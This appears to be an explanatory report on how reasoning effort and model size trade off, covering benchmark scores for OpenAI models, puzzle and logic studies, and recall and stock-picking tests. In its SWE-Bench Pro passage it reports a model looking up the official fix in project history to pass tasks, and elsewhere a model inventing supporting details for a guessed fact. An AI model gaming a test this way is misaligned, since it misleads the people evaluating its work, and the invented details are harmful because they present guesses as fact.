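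| Tau-Bench Airline (customer service) | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 |

OpenAI's full list has 19 rows, some of them for the same test with and without tools. The small model at high effort beat the large one at low effort on 14 of them, and on AIME it did so even at medium effort. On the other five, which were MMLU, Tau-Bench Airline and three versions of HealthBench, going from low to high effort raised the small model's score by at most six points.

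When both models ran at high effort, the small one scored higher in only one row, AIME 2025 with tools, by 98.7% to 97.9%. So extra thinking often let the small model catch up with the large model running at lower effort, but hardly ever with the large model at high effort.

Raising effort from low to high changed the large model's lead differently on each test. The lead shrank from 13.3 points to 0.8 on AIME 2025, but only from 10.3 to 8.6 on GPQA, where OpenAI attributes the small model's weaker knowledge to its size. On HealthBench it grew from 12.6 points to 15.1. The two models benefited about equally on AIME, since high effort removed 87% of the small model's errors and 85% of the large one's. The lead in points shrank there because both scores were approaching 100%.

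When Ruiloba Portilla compared the same pair by tokens used, the large model scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla then measured each model's gain from thinking by dividing the rise in score between low and high effort by the rise in the logarithm of the tokens used. On SciCode, which consists of programming problems from scientific research, the large model's gain was 5.15 times the small one's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service, the small model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that large models make better use of extra tokens on hard tests, while small models can still catch up on easier ones.

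The figure of 5.15 is less reliable than it looks, because each model's gain comes from just two scores per test and the ratio can be large only because the small model gained very little. OpenAI's scores, which don't adjust for the number of tokens, only partly fit the suggestion. On HealthBench's hard version, high effort added 7.2 points for the large model and 1.8 for the small one. But on SWE-bench Verified, which is not an easy test either, it added 14.5 points for the large model and 23.3 for the small one.

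The large model took nine times the training compute of the small one but has only 1.4 times the active parameters, so it must also have learned from roughly six times as much text, unless its training used the chips much less efficiently. The comparison is therefore a fair test of training compute, but it can't separate the effect of a bigger network from the effect of more training text.

OpenAI reports that the small model generates over 20,000 tokens of thinking per AIME problem on average. Because the two models differ so little in active parameters, the large one could generate about 14,000 tokens with the same amount of computation. The small model's main advantage is that it fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, while the large one needs an 80-gigabyte chip.

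### How the gap grows with the size of the problem

Benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so they show only roughly how a larger model's advantage changes with difficulty. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, used problems whose size they could set exactly. They asked models to add *n* numbers, check whether *n* brackets were properly nested, say whether a string of *n* digits had an even or odd number of ones, or find the number at a given position in a list. They varied *n* from 2 to 500, with 100 problems for each size.

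They tested five R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They described a model's chance of success with the formula

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the smallest imaginable problem, and p∞ is a floor the model reaches on very large ones, for example by guessing. The scale ν (nu) sets how slowly success falls as problems grow. A curve like this arises if a model has the same small chance of an uncorrected mistake at every step, because it must complete all *n* steps without one.

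For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If the floor is zero and p₀ is 1, the smallest model makes an error on about one number in 27, and the largest on about one in 364. The chance of adding 100 numbers correctly is then about 2% for the smallest and 76% for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models could handle larger problems, but with diminishing returns. The other three tasks showed the same pattern.

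A made-up example shows what this means for repeated attempts. Suppose a small model succeeds with probability e^(−n/10) and a large one with probability e^(−n/20). The average number of attempts before the first success is one divided by that probability:

| Problem size | Attempts by the small model | Attempts by the large model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 403 | 20 | 20 |
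| 100 | about 22,000 | 148 | 148 |

Replacing one large-model attempt takes e^(n/20) small-model attempts. That number grows with the size of the problem, so no single exchange rate describes these two models.

The large model's attempts also take more compute. Laber and colleagues found that correct answers became longer as problems grew, but larger models needed about as many tokens as smaller ones, so the compute for an attempt is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. At the rate they measured for addition, a model needs about 2.7 times as many parameters to double ν. In the example, the small model therefore uses less total compute on problems smaller than about size 20. At size 60, it uses about seven times as much as the large model, even if picking out the right answer takes no compute.

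This account has limits. If the floor is above zero, the number of attempts needed eventually stops growing, but on the yes-or-no tasks a high floor only reflects guessing. The models also came from two families, which could account for some of the differences between sizes. Most importantly, each model determined how long it thought, up to 75,000 tokens, so the study shows how small models fail on large problems at their usual thinking length, but not whether making them check their work for longer would raise ν.

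### GPT-5.6 in three sizes

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, lets users choose both model size and effort setting. It comes in three sizes, Luna (small), Terra (medium) and Sol (large), and *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) counts five or six effort settings for each. In a separate note, Raschka treats the sizes as different levels of training compute and the effort settings as different levels of test-time compute. The match is loose, because OpenAI's announcement gives prices for the three models but no parameter counts.

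Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured accuracy at each setting up to "extra high", one below the top. Terminal-Bench sets tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro sets software issues from real projects:

| Test | Luna low | Luna extra high | Sol low | Sol extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 75.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
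| GPQA Diamond | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 70.8% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 47.7% | 56.8% | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Luna at extra high effort tied with Sol at low effort on AIME and trailed it by one percentage point on GPQA, five of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, and one of 44 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. On these tests, extra thinking made up for nearly all of the difference between the two models when Sol stayed at low effort.

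Luna also gained more from thinking than Sol did, and Sol's having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference. Raising effort from low to extra high removed 45% of Luna's errors on GPQA and 42% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 23% and 24% of Sol's. If training and thinking strengthened each other on these tests, the stronger model should have gained more.

The last row is labeled "corrected" because the original version of SWE-Bench Pro let agents read the project's history, which sometimes contained the official fix. On that version, Luna scored 84.1% at extra high effort, while Sol scored only 61.4% at low. Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Luna's score fell by 27 points, and Sol did no better at extra high than at low. Much of the apparent benefit of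 longer thinking had come from finding the official fix.

At launch, Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much as Sol's. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, Luna scored 51 points on the company's index of general ability at $0.21 per task, Terra scored 55 at $0.55, and Sol scored 59 at $1.04. For each Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol did at least as well for the same price or less. Raschka reads a chart of coding scores as suggesting that Luna at extra high effort may be both better and cheaper than Sol at medium.

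Model size mattered more on some of the hardest tests. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Luna scored 62.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and Sol 64.6%. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Luna scored 58.5% and Sol 83%, and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, Luna scored 0.18% and Sol 7.78%. With only one score per model on each test, we can't tell whether Sol would still score higher at low effort.

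### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2: size, effort and release date

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a larger model than the Sol line, on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6 Sol on September 22. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Astra cost five times as much.

In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, Astra scored 46 at low effort, 50 at medium and 53 at maximum, and cost $0.82 per task at low effort. GPT-6 Sol scored about 48 at maximum effort, inferred from the differences in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and cost $1.05 per task. The smaller model at maximum effort therefore scored about two points higher than the larger one at low effort, but it cost more per task and scored lower than Astra at medium.

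Extra effort has diminishing returns, which helps to explain this. On a later version of the index, with different tests, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores as 43 at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum. Medium effort used 1.8 times as many tokens as low and scored nine points higher. Maximum effort used three times as many tokens as medium but scored only five points higher. If Sol's curve has a similar shape, a user who already runs Sol at maximum is paying for the tokens that improve its score least, and may do better with Astra at a modest setting.

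A week after releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points higher at maximum effort and cost 31% less per task. It used only about 10% to 30% more tokens at each setting, too few to explain much of the gain, given how little Astra improved between medium and maximum effort. At $0.72 per task, GPT-6.1 Sol was better and cheaper than Astra at low effort. But it was a newer model, so its lead over Astra reflects both more thinking and better training.

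The same problem affects the most striking comparison of the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was running at maximum effort, so a lower effort setting doesn't explain the tie. Sol still scored below the large model of its own generation, GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 62. The result shows that a small model can match a large one released ten weeks earlier. Most of the saving comes from lower token prices. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, which alone would bring the cost per task down to 20%, so only the remaining reduction has to come from fewer tokens or larger discounts.

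A small model can cost more to run than a large one, despite its lower price per token, if it writes enough extra tokens. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Sol, the smaller model, cost 13.69 cents at maximum effort, while Astra cost 11.55 cents at high effort, even though Astra's tokens were four times as expensive. At those prices, Sol must have written nearly five times as many tokens. The comparison rests on a single informal prompt.

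### Tasks that higher effort fails

Average scores can hide losses on individual tasks. Sun and colleagues ran eight models, four proprietary and four open, on the same tasks at different effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, all eight failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. When Sol went from high effort to extra high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

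Chance could explain those eight failures, so they don't show that more thinking made the tasks harder for Sol. Each model tried each Terminal-Bench task only once per setting, and a model that usually succeeds will sometimes fail. If Sol had an 85% chance of solving each task at both settings, about 11 of the 89 tasks would switch from solved to failed by chance alone. Sun and colleagues also ran another software test four times per setting and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. Later experiments with puzzles give better evidence that thinking too long can do harm.

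The evidence on cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so the models didn't stop early when a task was easy. Turning reasoning off could also be expensive. On one set of agent tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it took more actions when it couldn't think first. It made 21.5 calls per task without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

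Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check rejects the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using extra high effort. Part of the improvement comes from the second attempt, which would help even at the same effort, so a fairer comparison would also give the highest setting two attempts. The method also needs a reliable check. Models that chose their own effort from the task description did no better overall than a random choice.

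Some models gain much more from higher effort than others. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical systems, high effort raised a Sol model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that run scientific experiments, found that Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't. In both studies the stronger or newer model gained more, the reverse of what happened with Luna and Sol.

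A model can also stop improving for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its thinking. On the data-analysis tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in effort up to extra high, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max did not improve above medium. Qwen has a smaller context window than the other models, and all 65 runs that ran out of context were Qwen's.

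## Puzzles and logic problems where longer thinking stops helping

In theory, thinking longer should let even a small language model solve very hard problems, because writing out steps allows longer calculations than its fixed number of layers can complete in one pass. Researchers have proved how much longer these calculations can be for transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models.

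### What written steps add in theory

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps, though some of the results rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures. In the table, n is the length of the question in tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | It can't solve some simple serial problems, such as finding out whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
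| About log n (10 for a question of 1,000 tokens) | Hardly more, and still not the road problem |
| About n | It can imitate any machine that reads symbols one by one and switches between a fixed set of states |
| About n² | It can solve the road problem |
| Any fixed power of n | It can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n |

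The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, and the transformer can look back over these tokens to work out what the tape now contains. A calculation that takes the machine a thousand steps therefore takes about a thousand tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens.

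*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. In its experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks, such as applying a series of reorderings to a list, especially for transformers with few layers.

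None of these results requires a transformer to have more layers to solve a harder problem. In principle, a small transformer could even simulate a much larger transformer by running a program, if its text included the program and all the larger transformer's parameters.

But the theorems prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The proofs also assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw information from earlier text) and parameters that carry out every step perfectly. A real model makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, it will complete a 1,000-step calculation correctly 37% of the time and a 10,000-step one about once in 22,000 tries. How far extra thinking helps in practice therefore depends on how reliable the steps are and on whether the model corrects its errors.

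### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and checked every move with a program. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent.

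"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. To equalize test-time compute, the paper gave each model the same total number of tokens and compared the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, so the models that didn't think could make more attempts.

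On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better, which suggests that one long attempt can succeed where many short ones fail. On large puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero at every budget tested.

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they unexpectedly began to use fewer, although they had plenty left. This decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers.

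### What survives the objections

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the experiment counted failures to write out every move as failures of reasoning, included impossible puzzles, and wrongly measured difficulty by the number of moves.

The first two objections were partly right. A Tower of Hanoi move takes roughly ten tokens to write, so a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, more than the limit. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs, which need a boat that holds four people instead of three. But the main failures happened on much smaller puzzles. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move about 40 to 50 moves into it. Most failed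 the river puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution.

The river result supports the third objection, because the same models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles several times as long. Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating rule, while the river puzzle requires searching for moves that keep everyone safe. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are also rarer on the web, so models may have learned less about them in training.

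The "collapse" may be less mysterious than the word suggests. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, it also roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, so it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, which usually means zero or one success in 25 attempts. The observed drop to near zero therefore doesn't require a sudden limit on the model's ability. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude's first error came after about 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with 12.

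Critics also asked why the models had to list every move when they could have written a short program to generate them. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one wouldn't show understanding. That is a fair answer for these well-known puzzles, but listing many moves mainly tests how carefully a model carries out a method. A person who understood Tower of Hanoi perfectly might also make a mistake in a thousand moves.

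The experiment that gave models ready-made procedures is weaker evidence than it looks. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied the standard method, which the models probably knew already. For checkers, they supplied a general trial-and-error search, which takes more work to follow than writing out the answer.

Even so, these models were unreliable over long sequences of exact steps and didn't use the extra time they had. The researchers didn't force them to keep thinking on the large puzzles, so the results don't show whether more thinking would have helped.

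### A limit of 19 to 31 steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the transformer design limits how many exact steps a model can take. In their main test, a model must put a list of up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the whole list after each swap. A problem's depth is the fewest swaps that solve it. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

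They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the horizon. Across twelve models it ranged from 19 to 31. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy measured on problems deeper than 20 swaps:

| Model | Horizon | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 | 17% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 35% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 25% | 85% |
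| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 40% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 31 | 42% | 94% |

The last column is weak evidence about reasoning, because the solver was a program that finds the shortest solution and the model only had to call it and copy out the result.

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises as the model works. For GPT-4o, they estimate a 2% chance of error per step, plus another 0.1 percentage points for each step already taken. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then about

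e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This gives a success rate of 50% at 22 steps and 35% at 30. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the model would succeed 55% of the time at 30 steps. The formula fits the results well, but Guo and colleagues estimated its constants from those same results.

Guo and colleagues propose that attention spreads over more tokens as the text grows, so the model reads the current state of the list less accurately. The evidence is weak. By their own estimate, one layer of a GPT-4o-sized model can carry about 18,000 bits, while the order of 16 items takes only 44. Attention did spread out as models worked, but the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they didn't measure what causes the rest.

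They also tried to raise the limit by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, but it improved by only 0.9 percentage points. This result covers only one small model and one short round of imitation. It doesn't test reinforcement learning, which took thousands of rounds to produce new methods in the experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues.

Other results are evidence against a fixed limit. The horizon was about 20 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. The data from these four models fit equally well if the horizon is proportional to the number of parameters to the power 0.16, in which case doubling the horizon would take about 76 times as many parameters. Training seems to matter too, since o3-mini got further than the larger o3. In Apple's tests, models solved more than half of Tower of Hanoi puzzles that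 take around 100 moves, well beyond 31.

The theorems also allow a transformer with the right parameters to do this kind of task for far longer, so the horizon is better understood as a measurement of particular models under particular conditions. o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, so the experiment doesn't show how far either could have got by thinking longer. Asking models to reason longer and more carefully added only about one point, but that is a much weaker intervention than raising the effort setting.

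The newest model in either study is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so these figures don't establish limits for the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how many steps it can carry out correctly, because the benchmark's unfamiliar games also require a player to work out what to do.

### When direct answers beat written proofs

Models that write out their reasoning can also do worse than models that answer immediately when problems are longer than those they trained on. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims using words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each statement came with a proof that it was true or false. The researchers trained one set of models to write the proof before answering and another to answer immediately. The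 training problems had proofs up to the median length, and the test problems had longer ones.

The title refers to two shapes of task. A boule-shaped task, named after a round loaf, has many different problems that each take few steps, while a baguette-shaped task has little variety but takes many steps. Models that wrote proofs generally did better on boule-shaped tasks, and models that answered directly did better on baguette-shaped ones. The biggest gap was about 50 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two), which can have extremely long proofs.

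This seems to contradict the theory that written steps help most with long serial problems. But the models only had to answer true or false, and in a narrow family of problems they may be able to predict the answer from simple features of the statement, without a proof. The models that wrote proofs often failed because they never finished, and less often because they called a true statement false or a false one true.

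Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much simpler task, where a one-layer network had to determine whether two symbols belonged to the same chain. As the number of chains grew, a network that answered directly became less accurate on symbols further apart than those in training, while a network that listed the steps first stayed accurate. But to learn chains twice as long, the direct network needed to be twice as wide, and the one that listed the steps needed to be four times as wide. Their explanation is that a longer list makes the relevant symbol harder to pick out.

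A summary of the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) says that reasoning traces hurt when a task has little variety and each problem needs a long chain of steps. That conclusion is too broad for today's reasoning models, because the models in the experiment learned by imitating fixed proofs, including dead ends. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model find ways of working that suit it and rewards it for reaching an answer. The experiment does show that training a model to write long reasoning doesn't guarantee that it can handle reasoning longer than its examples.

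### When more thinking lowers the score

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they think longer. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to around 85% to 90% as it thought longer. When the distractions were computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%.

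The researchers varied thinking in two ways. In the first, they asked for a particular amount of thinking. In the second, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. The sharpest fall, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1, appeared only with the second method. Muennighoff and colleagues found with s1-32B that a model often writes more when it is already on the wrong track, so long answers can be worse even if the extra length didn't cause the errors. Claude's decline is stronger evidence because it appeared with both methods.

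Several patterns in the models' reasoning may explain why longer thinking stopped helping. Models tried to use all the information in the prompt, including the irrelevant parts. They also recognized famous problems and applied the usual solution even when the question was different. For example, one prompt mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. In their longest answers to logic-grid puzzles, models often tested too many possibilities and questioned sound deductions.

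On another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it thought longer. Showing it a few students with their actual grades largely fixed this, because the examples gave it information about which habits mattered that more thinking couldn't supply.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they thought longer. Their results show that longer thinking can hurt performance, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

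In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) also report a decline on ordinary tests. They controlled how long two 32-billion-parameter models thought by adding "Wait" to extend the thinking or by cutting it short, as in the s1 experiment, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a model trained on R1's reasoning rose from 28.2% at the smallest budget to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and then fell to 53.1%.

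The AIME decline is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues call it statistically significant, but their figures are inconsistent. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 24 answers that changed from wrong to right and 79 that changed from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 to begin with.

In one example, the model reached the correct answer of 220, decided it had counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 such changes from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake.

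Thinking at all nearly doubled the AIME score, and the loss from thinking too long was tiny by comparison, even taken at face value. The best amount of thinking also depended on the problem. On MATH, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest. A model could avoid most of the loss by stopping once it had a right answer, but it would have to recognize that the answer was right.

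## Recall, stock picking and research: tasks with little feedback

A model can check its steps while working on a mathematics problem, but it has much less to check against when it tries to remember an obscure fact, predict a share price or come up with a research idea. In experiments on recall and stock picking, extra thinking brought little measurable benefit, though for different reasons. In a test of research, models with a large budget fell far short of a human result, but the test didn't vary how much they could think.

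### Facts the model never stored

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric mostly ask for single facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. FRAMES often requires combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. To make the models think longer, the researchers raised the effort setting or the thinking budget, or added "Wait" up to 12 times. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

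Longer thinking rarely made the models more accurate. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed on any of the tests, even when it used more than eight times as many tokens. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budgets cut off their reasoning midway. Doubling the budget again didn't help.

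Thinking longer changed how often the models answered. From low to high effort, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new mistakes were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one example, its reasoning started with the guess that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", added made-up supporting details, and ended up fairly confident. Grok-3 mini made fewer mistakes when it thought longer, mostly because it declined more questions.

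Majority votes also reduced mistakes without adding many correct answers. With 15 attempts instead of one, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers fell by eight percentage points, again mostly because it declined to answer more often. Repeated attempts can therefore help show when a model lacks the answer, even when they can't supply it.

Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of progress with an argument from information theory. A model that thinks without outside help has only the question and its own parameters to work with. If its training data contained nothing about a stranger's birthday, no amount of thinking can improve on a guess. More generally, suppose a question has m equally likely answers and the model's parameters contain I bits of information about which one is right. The chance of a right answer is then at most

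(I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. The limit on the chance of a correct answer is 12% for a model that knows nothing and 54% for one that knows only the month (about 3.6 bits). The real chances are about 0.3% and 3%, so the limit is very loose. But like Stroebl and colleagues' formula for imperfect verifiers, it has no term for the amount of thinking.

This argument applies to facts that nobody could work out from other facts. The Pink Floyd question is different, because a model may have stored both dates and still need to connect them. Some thinking is useful there, as a comparison of models with and without it shows. The thinking averaged between about 190 and 1,000 tokens per question, and the scores are percentages of right answers:

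| Model | SimpleQA, no thinking | SimpleQA, some thinking | FRAMES, no thinking | FRAMES, some thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

Part of GPT-5's jump on FRAMES comes from the fact that it declined to answer 75% of the questions when it didn't think. But its accuracy on the questions it did answer was also higher with thinking, at 81% compared with 58% without.

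The table also suggests that a better model can raise this ceiling. With some thinking, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high on SimpleQA as GPT-5 mini, even though the researchers told GPT-5, but not GPT-5 mini, to answer only when sure, which should have lowered its score. Further thinking did not consistently raise GPT-5 mini's score. Missing knowledge may also help explain why extra effort hardly raised gpt-oss-20b's score on HealthBench.

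A search tool can supply the missing facts. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, it used nearly 20 times as many tokens with no gain in accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by more than ten points. When a model can search, extra thinking helps it choose what to look up next and interpret the results.

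Although the experiments continued until March 2026, the newest models tested date from August 2025. Newer models may be better at working out facts from related ones, but they still can't recall a fact they never stored and can't work out.

### Prices that may already contain the answer

In stock picking, the missing information may not be available to anyone. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether more thinking helps language models choose stocks. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 heavily traded US stocks by how well it expected them to do over the next five trading days. A program then bought the ten highest-scoring stocks and bet against the ten lowest-scoring. It held each position for five days and deducted 0.1% for every trade.

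The researchers kept the prompt, the data and the trading rules fixed and varied only the model's effort setting. They tested three models on three kinds of input: numerical data such as past returns and trading volume, news articles, and the same articles with names and dates removed. The table shows how low effort changed the average daily return, in hundredths of a percentage point, compared with no thinking (or minimal thinking for Gemini, which has no setting that guarantees none):

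| Model | Numerical data | News | News without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Chance could explain all nine results. The largest is equivalent to about 15 percentage points a year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 49. The models made more than 800,000 predictions in total, but each comparison uses only 241 daily differences in return, and stock returns vary a lot from day to day. Chen and Wang would count a gain of about 0.6 points a year as worthwhile, but the study could reliably detect only effects of roughly 16 to 48 points, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement.

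Low effort appeared to do harm in one case. When they ran each model three times on a sample of 48 days, it reduced DeepSeek's returns on news without names in all three runs, by an average of 9.0 hundredths of a point a day, more than chance would easily explain. But the three runs used the same market days, and the same comparison over the full year showed a small gain, so the loss may have more to do with those 48 days than with thinking.

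The models also differed greatly in how much they thought, which the effort labels don't show. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 371,323 thinking tokens in the whole study. Even if all of them came from its 4,044 low-effort tasks, each covering 25 stocks, it used fewer than four thinking tokens per stock. DeepSeek, which also ran at high and maximum effort, averaged about 900 per stock across its three thinking levels. Only DeepSeek's results provide much evidence about long thinking, and on the 48 days that Chen and Wang examined most closely, maximum effort never beat no thinking.

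A smarter model might not have done better either. In an efficient market, prices already reflect public information, because traders who find a reliable pattern exploit it until it disappears. The news in this experiment came out before the market opened, and the program bought at the opening price, so other traders had time to react first. If public information is only enough to pick the better of two stocks 51% of the time, no forecaster relying on it can do better than that on average.

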